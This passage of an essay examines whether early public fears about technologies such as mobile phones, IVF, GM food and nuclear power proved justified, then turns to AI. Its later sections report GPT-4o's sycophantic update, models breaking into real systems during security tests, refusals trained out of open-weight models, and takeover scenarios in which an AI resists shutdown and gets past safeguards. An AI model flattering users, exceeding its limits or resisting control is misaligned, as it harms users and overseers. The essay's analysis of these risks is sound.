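Scientists have since learned more about several of the fears that Hansen and Tickner left undecided, including the fear that mobile phones cause brain tumours. Most of the long-term evidence that was missing in 2013 is now available. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 papers for the World Health Organization and found, with moderate certainty, that phones probably do not cause brain tumours. They found no increase even among people who had used phones for ten years or more. In the same year Maria Feychting and colleagues, who had followed more than 250,000 users for about seven years, reported no clear excess of tumours among those who had made the most calls.

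Joel Moskowitz of the University of California, Berkeley, and four Korean researchers had reached the opposite conclusion in 2020. Skeptic, a magazine that examines doubtful scientific claims, calls Moskowitz a leader in the campaign to warn people about wireless technology. Most of the studies his team pooled had asked people with tumours to remember how much they had used their phones, and people looking for a reason for their tumour may overestimate their use. Feychting's volunteers described their phone use before any of them fell ill, so her result deserves more weight. Some doubt remains because male rats exposed to strong radio waves for most of their lives developed more heart tumours in a 2018 American government study.

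In 2014 Belgium banned the sale of mobile phones designed for children under seven. If the recent findings also hold for young children, whom researchers have studied less, the ban will have guarded against a harm that the phones don't cause.

The FDA restricted silicone breast implants in 1992 because it suspected that they caused diseases of the immune system. A 1999 review by the Institute of Medicine found no good evidence of this, and the agency let the implants back on the general market in 2006. Doctors then linked implants with a textured surface to a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and in 2019 the manufacturer Allergan recalled its textured implants worldwide. Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, which concerns the risk "originally suspected", the 1992 restriction looks like an error, even though it may have protected some women from a cancer that nobody had thought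 of. The American Council on Science and Health had left implants off its list because the question was still unsettled, and the link to lymphoma supports that decision.

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease, should never have been in the undecided group. Scientists widely accept that people caught the human form by eating infected beef, and it has killed 178 people in Britain. The European Environment Agency's own 2001 report had treated the case as a failure to act on warnings.

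Experts still disagree about bisphenol A, a chemical once common in plastic baby bottles. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily intake it considers safe by a factor of 20,000, and the European Union has since banned the chemical from most food packaging. Germany's risk assessment institute thinks the safe amount is about 1,000 times higher than the European figure. Some undecided fears later turn out to be false and others real, so nobody can safely count them all as one or the other.

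### Collections of old fears

Popular articles about old fears give the opposite impression from the European Environment Agency's reports. TechRadar's *12 technologies that scared the world senseless*, for example, says that when the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, people thought the human body was not made to travel at 30 miles an hour. The claim Mr Hardy repeated in Ottawa, about cars at 100 kilometres an hour, is similar.

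Writers of such articles choose fears that now sound absurd, so they leave out the warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol. Even for a single technology, they pick the silliest fear and omit the sensible ones. Railway passengers could survive travelling at 30 miles an hour, but people who worried about being run over were right. At the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, a locomotive struck and killed William Huskisson, a member of Parliament. Collisions and boiler explosions killed many others before the railways had proper signals and brakes. The examples in both the articles and the agency's 2001 report were selected after their outcomes were known, so someone who read only the articles would think early fears are always wrong, while someone who read only the report would think they are always right.

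### When a warning prevents the harm

A fear may look mistaken because people acted on it. In the 1990s many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might read the year as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and air traffic control could fail. The US government estimated that American companies and public bodies spent about $100 billion finding and repairing the faults. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people decided the warnings had been a false alarm.

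The New Year of 2000 may have passed quietly because the danger was small, or because engineers had removed it. One way to tell is to look at places that prepared less. The economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that countries and small businesses that had made little effort also had few serious problems, and he concluded that much of the money spent on preparation was wasted. But many of those countries depended less on old computers, and they benefited from software that American firms had already repaired.

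Tests from before the deadline are better evidence, because they do not depend on how things turned out. When engineers set a computer's clock forward, some programs failed. One that nobody had repaired properly miscalculated the ages of pregnant women at a hospital in Sheffield, England. By the time staff found the fault in May 2000, it had given 154 women wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. So the fault was real and worth repairing in important systems, but the predictions of general collapse were probably exaggerated.

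Anyone counting false alarms has to estimate what would have happened in each case if nobody had acted on the warning, or they will count the most successful warnings as mistakes. This is easier for swine flu than for the ozone layer. The American vaccinations cannot explain why swine flu did not spread, because it did not spread in countries that had vaccinated nobody either. For the ozone layer, scientists have to use a model to estimate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol.

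### Fears that nobody would survive to count

People have feared the end of the world many times, and it has not ended. This record is much weaker evidence about the next such fear than it looks, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

Suppose that humanity has adopted ten technologies that some people thought might destroy it. If all ten were safe, people were certain to survive them. If each had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten was about 35 per cent. In either case, any historian looking back will find that none of the ten feared extinctions happened. The asbestos workers who took comfort from the pensioners' party made a similar mistake, though they could have asked what had happened to the colleagues who did not come.

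Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence that past technologies were safe. Some argue that people were more likely to survive if the technologies were safe, so having survived should make them somewhat more confident. Others reply that anyone who can ask the question must have survived, so survival isn't evidence either way. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting blind spot an "anthropic shadow". They argued that it hides the worst disasters, especially recent ones, from the historical record and so leads people to underestimate how often such disasters happen. Even if survival does count as evidence, ten survivals would only about triple the odds that the technologies were safe, which is not much reassurance if the risk is extinction.

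Smaller accidents are more informative because people survive to count them. Engineers study near-meltdowns to judge whether a reactor might melt down. This works only if the worst accidents tend to follow smaller ones with the same causes.

When a feared disaster has no smaller accidents to learn from, people have to examine how it would happen. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. The record of earlier explosives could not settle the question, so Hans Bethe and others did the calculations and found that the reaction would lose heat faster than it produced it. The first test went ahead in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite. But physicists at the same laboratory overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium when they designed a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954, and it exploded with two and a half times the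 force they expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died.

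## Whether people stop fearing a technology as its use spreads

In 1941 Mary Preston, an American paediatrician, reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. Today many parents would be glad to find a child listening to a radio play. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) treats Preston's warning as one of many that the public dropped without finding out whether they were justified. Hansen and Tickner needed years of research to judge whether a fear was mistaken, but people can stop being afraid before such research is finished.

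### Dread and unfamiliarity

Sunstein explains the fear of nuclear power by arguing that people worry most about unfamiliar risks. If he is right, fear should fade with use. Research by the American psychologist Paul Slovic suggests that unfamiliarity is only part of the explanation, and probably the smaller part.

In the late 1970s Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while a group of risk experts ranked them 20th and seventh. The researchers also asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether the risk was voluntary and how soon it would do harm.

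In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that most of these qualities fell into two groups. The first, "dread risk", is high when people feel they cannot control a hazard, when it could kill many people at once, and when the people in danger are not the ones who benefit. The second, "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to do harm or poorly understood by scientists. How dangerous the public thought a hazard was, and how strictly they wanted it regulated, depended most on dread risk. Experts' judgements of danger mostly followed the number of deaths a year.

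People find a technology less strange as its use spreads, but wider use does not give them control over it or rule out a disaster. People who have lived beside a reactor for thirty years know it well but still cannot shut it down. Slovic's findings therefore give reason to expect fear of radio to fade sooner than fear of nuclear power, but they do not prove it, because he compared many hazards at one time and did not follow any of them over the years.

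### Panics that end without a verdict

Orben thinks that panics about technology repeat in four stages. A new technology becomes popular and the public grows worried, usually about children. Politicians ask scientists whether the worry is justified. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. They first ask whether the new one harms children in general, and only later ask which children and which uses. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and public attention moves to it.

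The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency in 1954, and his work helped bring in legal restrictions on them. Teenage violence continued, and adults now blame video games, online videos and song lyrics for it.

If Orben is right, the end of a panic is not evidence that the technology was harmless, so the public's indifference to radio is no reason to dismiss fears about smartphones. But her examples come almost entirely from children's entertainment, where there is always a newer product to worry about. People who live near a chemical works may have no newer worry to distract them from it.

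Some fears also last longer than her account suggests. Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, asked 1,500 American adults in December 2019 what was corrupting the young. Seventy-three per cent blamed social media, 5 per cent radio and 2 per cent novels. Thirty-one per cent still blamed television, which had been in most American homes for more than sixty years.

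Protzko and Schooler found that people were about 9 percentage points more likely to blame something they had not grown up with for an apparent decline in children. The gap shrank to 4 points after they accounted for some things, such as social media, drawing more blame from everyone. Because they compared each person's answers about different things, general pessimism about young people cannot explain the gap. But they questioned everybody only once, and they began by telling people that children today appeared to be in decline. Their results suggest that a fear could fade without anyone changing their mind, as people who grew up without the technology die and people who grew up with it take their place.

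### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, is a common example of a fear that faded. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said that producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Gallup polled 2,684 Americans less than two weeks later, and Kiefer reports in *Gallup Brain* that 60 per cent favoured IVF and 28 per cent opposed it.

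Commentators often cite this change of opinion when they predict that the public will get used to cloning or "designer babies". The campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, in *Happy Birthday Louise*, replies that the public approved of IVF from the start. That fits the 1978 poll but leaves out the one from 1969. The two polls are hard to compare, since Gallup's question reminded people of couples who could not otherwise have a child. In any case, wide use cannot explain what Americans thought in August 1978, when Louise Brown was the only IVF baby in the world.

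Many of those who approved also wanted more evidence. The US government's Ethics Advisory Board described a Harris poll of 1,501 American women that same month. Eighty-five per cent thought IVF should be an option for couples who could not otherwise have children, but 63 per cent wanted it banned as standard practice until researchers knew whether it made birth defects more likely. According to *A Baby Named Louise*, doctors gave Louise Brown more than 60 tests in her first days to convince sceptics that she was normal. But one healthy baby proves very little. If about 3 per cent of babies have a serious birth defect and IVF had doubled that to 6 per cent, Louise would still have had a 94 per cent chance of avoiding one. By 2003 more than a million IVF babies had been born, enough to rule out the disaster some critics had expected, though researchers did find slightly more birth defects among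 them.

The best record of opinion is from Australia, where pollsters asked the same question about IVF for infertile married couples in 14 surveys. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports that 77 per cent approved in 1981. Approval fell by 8 points the next year, possibly because of publicity about discarded embryos, but had reached 86 per cent by 2001, when nearly two in every 100 Australian babies were conceived by IVF. Most people therefore approved of IVF before it was common, and approval rose only 9 points over twenty years.

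In the same surveys, the added support may have come from undecided people rather than opponents. Between 1982 and 1993, approval for letting couples donate spare embryos rose from 45 to 65 per cent. Disapproval stayed at 30 per cent, while the undecided share fell from 25 to 5 per cent.

Some objections to IVF do not concern the baby's health, so healthy births could not remove them. In May 2024, 82 per cent of Americans told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable, but only 49 per cent said the same of destroying frozen embryos created through IVF, and 43 per cent disagreed. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* reports that strong disapproval of using IVF to choose a child's sex rose among Australians from 31 per cent in 2007 to 40 per cent in 2016.

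### Modified food and nuclear power

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. By 2018 modified varieties made up more than 90 per cent of the country's maize and soya, and most Americans had been eating ingredients made from them for two decades. Yet the share of adults who thought modified food was worse for their health rose from 39 per cent in 2016 to 51 per cent in 2019, according to the Pew Research Center, even though a review by the National Academies of Sciences had found no good evidence that it was. In the European Union, where people ate much less modified food, the share of those surveyed who opposed encouraging it rose from 57 per cent in 2005 to 61 per cent in 2010.

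The wide use of modified crops did little to make them familiar, because shoppers could not see which foods contained them. Most of the benefit also went to farmers, who found it easier to control weeds and insects. In July 2016 Vermont began to require labels on modified food. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys from before and after the change and found that opposition to modified food fell by about a fifth in Vermont relative to the rest of the country. The labels gave no new information about safety, but Kolodinsky and Lusk suggested that they gave people a sense of control, which would fit Slovic's account of dread.

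Opinion about nuclear power has moved in both directions. In 1975 a Harris poll found 63 per cent of Americans in favour of building more nuclear plants and 19 per cent against. Opposition grew after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and again after Chernobyl. Gallup, which has asked a similar question since 1994, found support at 62 per cent in 2010, 44 per cent in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025.

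Reactors supplied about a fifth of American electricity throughout those fifteen years, so the spread of the technology cannot explain either the fall or the recovery. Support was 57 per cent in a poll that ended days before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, and 57 per cent again a year later, so the disaster does not explain the fall well either. Support was lowest when oil and gas were cheap, and it rose as Americans became more worried about energy supplies. Some people who now support nuclear power may fear an accident as much as they ever did, but be more convinced that they need the electricity.

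Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist questioned several hundred people in Switzerland about nuclear power five months before the Fukushima accident, and questioned the same people again just after it. On average, the respondents trusted nuclear power less and found it less acceptable after the accident. Both before and after, their willingness to accept reactors depended on the benefits they saw as well as the risks.

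### Four reasons why fear fades

People may stop fearing a technology because they have better evidence about it, have grown used to it, can see what they personally gain from it, or find it impractical to refuse. Only better evidence helps show whether the fear was justified. Asbestos was killing people for most of the twentieth century, even though it was familiar, useful and hard to avoid.

These causes are difficult to separate because they often arrive together. Every healthy IVF baby was some evidence that the procedure was safe, and was also what infertile couples wanted. When Louise Brown was six weeks old, she appeared in a British television documentary. *Looking into the Test Tube*, a history of the documentary, describes how the programme's many shots of a bonny baby linked IVF with happy families. Viewers could see what the Browns had gained, though not whether later IVF babies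 would be healthy.

Learning about a technology's benefits can make people less afraid of it, even when they learn nothing about its dangers. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues gave volunteers information about technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. Those who read only that a technology had large benefits often then judged it less risky. Familiarity can have a similar effect. Robert Zajonc found in 1968 that the more often volunteers had seen a nonsense word, the more likely they were to guess that it meant something good.

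People who keep using a technology may be resigned to it rather than approve of it. In 2015 Joseph Turow and colleagues reported that 58 per cent of Americans wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had accepted that they had little. They kept using the internet, so a company looking only at its sales would have thought they were content. Resignation sometimes changes what people think. The psychologist Kristin Laurin questioned San Franciscans just before and just after the city restricted sales of bottled water. They viewed the ban more favourably once it was in force, before they could have learned much about its effects. The study concerned a law rather than a technology, but workers may adjust in the same way when their employer introduces new software.

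Most of these surveys ask only about approval, which is not enough to distinguish the four causes. Pollsters could do more to separate them. If better evidence is reducing a fear, people who do not use the technology should also become less afraid, provided they hear about the research. If personal benefit is the cause, fear should fall mostly among people who gain something. People who are merely resigned should say that they would give up the technology if everyone else did.

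### Concern about AI

Americans became more worried about AI as they began to use it. In Pew's surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in August 2023. That share had hardly changed by June 2025, at 50 per cent, although the share who had ever used ChatGPT almost doubled, from 18 per cent in the summer of 2023 to 34 per cent in early 2025.

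Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, found a clearer rise in worry in other countries. They surveyed people in 17 countries in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and again about two years later. The share who were worried about AI rose from 49 to 62 per cent, although many more people were using it at work.

Answers to a different question showed the opposite trend. Gallup and Bentley University found that 40 per cent of Americans in 2023 thought AI did more harm than good, but only 31 per cent did in 2025, when most thought it did equal amounts of both. Someone can reasonably believe that AI has done less damage than they expected and still worry about what comes next.

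The most recent of these polls, by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A single poll cannot show whether concern is rising, and "too fast" does not always mean the same fear. One truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving lorries.

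Trends for AI are also harder to interpret than trends for IVF. Australians in 2001 were judging much the same procedure as in 1981, but Americans in 2026 were judging far more capable systems than in 2021. People may have grown used to the older systems and become alarmed by the newer ones, and a single question about "AI" would not show this. Americans had also heard the leaders of AI companies call for a slowdown, which gave them a reason to worry whether or not they used AI.

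*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some concerns about AI may subside as societies adapt, as earlier fears about portable cameras did. That may well happen with some uses of AI. But opinion of the internet worsened after people already knew the technology well. *Cyberdelics in context* describes how, over two decades, people who had seen digital technology as a source of personal freedom came to associate it with addiction, manipulation and surveillance.

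Surveys often find that people who use AI are less afraid of it than people who don't, but this does not show that use reduces fear. Suppose that 60 people in a group of 100 are afraid of AI. If 10 of them and 30 of the others start using it, 25 per cent of users will be afraid, compared with 83 per cent of non-users, even though nobody has changed their mind. If more of the fearful people later have to use AI for work, the share of users who are afraid will rise, even if nobody becomes more afraid.

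To find out whether using a technology changes how people feel about it, researchers have to question the same people before and after they start, or choose at random who gets to use it. Few studies of AI do either. In an experiment published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals two writing tasks and offered a randomly chosen half of them ChatGPT for the second. Those who had it worked faster and wrote better. They also became more excited about automation than the others, but more worried too, perhaps because a tool that did so much of their work might also replace them. They had used it for less than an hour, however, and people who have worked with AI for years may feel differently.

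## Which harms from AI could be undone after wide use

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within about five days. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see that the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

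Nobody could have removed leaded petrol from the world's filling stations that quickly. But people can undo only some of AI's harms this way. The table lists five kinds of harm, from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| Harm | Can people stop it? | Can they repair the damage? | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in a hosted model | Within days | Often, but not what users did on its advice | Yes |
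| Harmful dependence on AI at work or school | Over months or years | Mostly, if people can relearn lost skills | Early signs |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | Never completely, because copies remain | It depends on the misuse | Yes, in cybercrime |
| Deaths, leaked secrets and published dangerous knowledge | Only future cases | No | Leaks have; lawsuits allege deaths; a mass attack is a forecast |
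| Permanent loss of human control | No | No | No, this is a forecast |

### A fault on the developer's own servers

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, though none measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". The flattery probably came in part from a training change that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, since people tend to like answers that agree with them.

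A larger trial of the same kind would probably have missed the fault too, because it would also have measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases them. Staff recognised the problem only after two days of general use, which fits Gans's argument that some harms are hard to find before many people use a system.

OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the old version and ChatGPT ran on servers it controlled. It could not undo what people had done on the model's advice. If someone had resigned from a job, for example, restoring the old version did not get the job back.

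The update's short life also helped, since hardly anyone could have grown attached to it in a few days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o itself had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. So many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 posts on X from the first days of the protest. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One person had used it as a "partner" in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why people resisted than of how many did.

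In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, or 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The protest had delayed the withdrawal by six months. The delay did little harm if GPT-4o was safe, but it would have been serious if the model had a dangerous fault. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) repeats one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety problem.

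The users could not reverse the decision themselves. On 17 February OpenAI also removed ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Wu found that the latest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had already begun building their own imitations.

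### Dependence at work and in schools

The American food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it might need six months to replace one Chinese AI model embedded in a larger system. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) takes these figures from a report that two Republican committee chairmen published on 20 November 2026.

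The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compare Chinese open-weight models with telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Lawmakers warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees' chairmen expect that removing entrenched Chinese models would also take years and cost taxpayers billions.

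DoorDash's estimate suggests that a single company could manage it faster than that, since replacing software requires no work on masts. The chairmen also want a national effort to build American open models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger of the Chinese ones. Finding the models may take longer than replacing them. A phone company knows where its masts are, whereas anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other firms buy. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so an official could not trace the models through invoices either.

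The chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", which would record the AI components in a product. This would require little now and make a later withdrawal much quicker without committing anyone to a ban, so it is an option in Sunstein's sense. They would also bar Chinese models now from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would be a partial withdrawal from the places where a hidden fault could do the most damage.

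Open weights protect a company from losing a model it depends on. If Alibaba stopped offering Qwen, Airbnb could keep running its copies, an option GPT-4o's admirers did not have. The protection covers only the versions a company already has. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

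Schools have tried to withdraw AI from pupils who were already using it. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on generative AI in its elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York had already blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, but it dropped that restriction in May.

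A school district can control its own computers but not a pupil's phone at home, so any such ban is partial. Acemoglu and Lensman suggested that schools might be unable to give up language models, but the new bans show that school authorities are still willing to try. Giving them up may be easier now than in twenty years, because most of today's teachers learned to write, and to teach writing, without AI.

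Withdrawing AI becomes harder as people lose the skills it has replaced. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign AI to clinics at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. If AI was the cause, these doctors could recover their skill with practice. A hospital whose whole staff had trained with AI would first have to find someone to teach them to work without it.

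### Copies that nobody can recall

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies kept circulating after Meta asked websites to take them down. A leak or theft can therefore make a model impossible to recall, even if its developer meant to control it.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can train the refusals away. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, doing this to one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. People can also weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. A licence can forbid misuse but is hard to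 enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

A government could still reduce the use of an open model. The largest open models have about a trillion parameters and need expensive servers, so most people use them through hosting companies, which officials can order to stop offering them. Many users also switch to newer models on their own. But a criminal group with its own copy and hardware can keep using the model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

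If nobody can recall an open model, defenders have to prepare before it comes out. They have roughly as long as it takes an open model to match the first closed model with a dangerous ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the first day a public closed model had reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the gap grows every day until a better open model appears.

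Other measures of how far open models trail private ones give somewhat different gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own index since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap for cybersecurity alone. The gap was shorter than Barry's figure for one important skill, building complete cyberattacks. In September 2026 an American developer reported that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Defenders may get more time than these figures suggest if developers give them early access to private models, since companies may reach a given level of capability well before they release anything.

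A delay of a few months helps more when defenders can work quickly. Suppose an organisation's engineers know of 100 serious flaws and repair a fifth of the remaining ones each month. After three months 51 are left, and after six months 26. A small hospital that also starts with 100 but repairs only a twentieth each month still has 86 after three months and 74 after six. Doubling the delay from three months to six helps the first organisation about twice as much as the hospital.

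Publishing a fix also carries a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open model could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Fixing a flaw early therefore does little good if the update takes weeks to reach users.

Defenders were already under strain by October 2026, when so many critical flaws came to light that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks more people and money are now going into repairs, and that even the strain on emergency teams looks like "the system working". He also expects the number of newly discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time. If he is right, the delay has been useful but too short to finish the repairs.

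Delay helps less against a biological attack, because protecting people takes longer than updating software. The first Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed unusually fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, longer than any of the gaps above. Governments could use the time to stock protective equipment or tighten controls on synthetic DNA, but they would have to begin as soon as a closed model showed the dangerous ability.

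### Deaths, secrets and dangerous knowledge

In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. CBS News's *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Eight state attorneys general also sued the company on 14 October, accusing it of various illegal practices, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The courts have not yet decided whether these allegations are true.

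If the families are right, no court can undo their loss. But once OpenAI knew the cause, it could change the model for every user within days and prevent further deaths, whereas people still die from asbestos long after it is banned.

A leak is easier to remedy if the leaked information can be changed. A bank can change a leaked password, which makes the old one useless. In 2023 Samsung found that engineers had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. The company restricted the use of such tools, partly because it would struggle to retrieve or delete data on other companies' servers. Samsung could rewrite its code at some expense, but patients whose medical records leak cannot change their medical histories.

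Switching off a model is only the first step in repairing the harm it has done. In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. A developer can end such a test as soon as it notices the break-in, and the organisation can fix the weakness that let the model in. But they still have to work out what the model read, copied or altered, and someone outside the test may have picked up whatever it left behind.

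Leaking knowledge of how to cause mass harm is worse than leaking a password, which can be replaced, because nobody can change the chemistry or biology involved. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that an AI model for drug discovery had proposed thousands of possibly toxic molecules within hours. They published a warning but withheld the list of molecules, which they could still release later but could not have withdrawn once it was public. No publicly known attack has used knowledge from an AI model to kill large numbers of people, so this danger remains a forecast.

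### Losing control for good

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the term "permanent human disempowerment" for a future in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but have no meaningful influence over where their civilisation is going and no realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions to AI would not cause this as long as people kept some realistic way to take back control. A government that let AI run its tax office, for example, might still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the law.

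For people to lose control suddenly, an AI system would need to act on its own, obtain the computers, money or equipment it required, and keep running despite attempts to switch it off. It would also have to get past safeguards before anyone could respond, and then keep people from regaining control. The test incidents of 2026 are some evidence that a model can act outside the limits its developer intended, but they are not evidence of the later steps, because people could still stop the tests. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence, and they point out that many such scenarios depend on abilities no AI system has yet shown.

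Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control without any AI system rebelling, through a series of decisions that might each look sensible to the manager or minister making them. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to run. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, resign or refuse an order. If AI did most of this work more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to serve people. Voters might try to correct this through the law, but firms that had grown rich from AI could spend money to block reform.

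A loss of human control to AI would be permanent only if the chance of recovery kept shrinking. Suppose that people who had lost control had a 40 per cent chance of regaining it in each decade. The chance that they would still be without it after a century would be less than 1 per cent. But suppose that the chance halved every decade, to 20 per cent, then 10, then 5, as skills faded and AI took over more of the institutions people might have used to regain control. They would then have about a 39 per cent chance of never regaining it. Someone who forecasts a permanent loss therefore has to explain both why people would lose control and why recovery would keep getting harder.

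A common objection is that institutions adapt. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) observes that societies eventually found ways to govern the effects of printing, factories, nuclear weapons and the internet, though often only after decades. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect slow adoption to give institutions time to adapt. In their view, people who notice that they are losing influence will pass laws, form unions and vote for different leaders long before it is too late.

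Kulveit and colleagues reasonably reply that people could force institutions to adapt in the past because those institutions needed them. Factory workers won shorter hours partly because the owners could not run the machines alone. If AI takes away that bargaining power, past adaptation is a poor guide to whether institutions will adapt again. But people can keep influence without doing much paid work. Politicians court pensioners, for example, because they vote and own property. Legal rights may therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while most other people still work. No society has tested whether those rights would last if almost nobody's work were needed.

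Makrehchi also accepts that AI may involve "one-way doors", including runaway automation, and suggests a test of whether AI resembles earlier technologies. It does if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, but not if change overwhelms them within months. This test would help with a gradual loss of control, because people would have time to look at the result, but it would be of little use against a sudden one.

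### How AI compares with lead and CFCs

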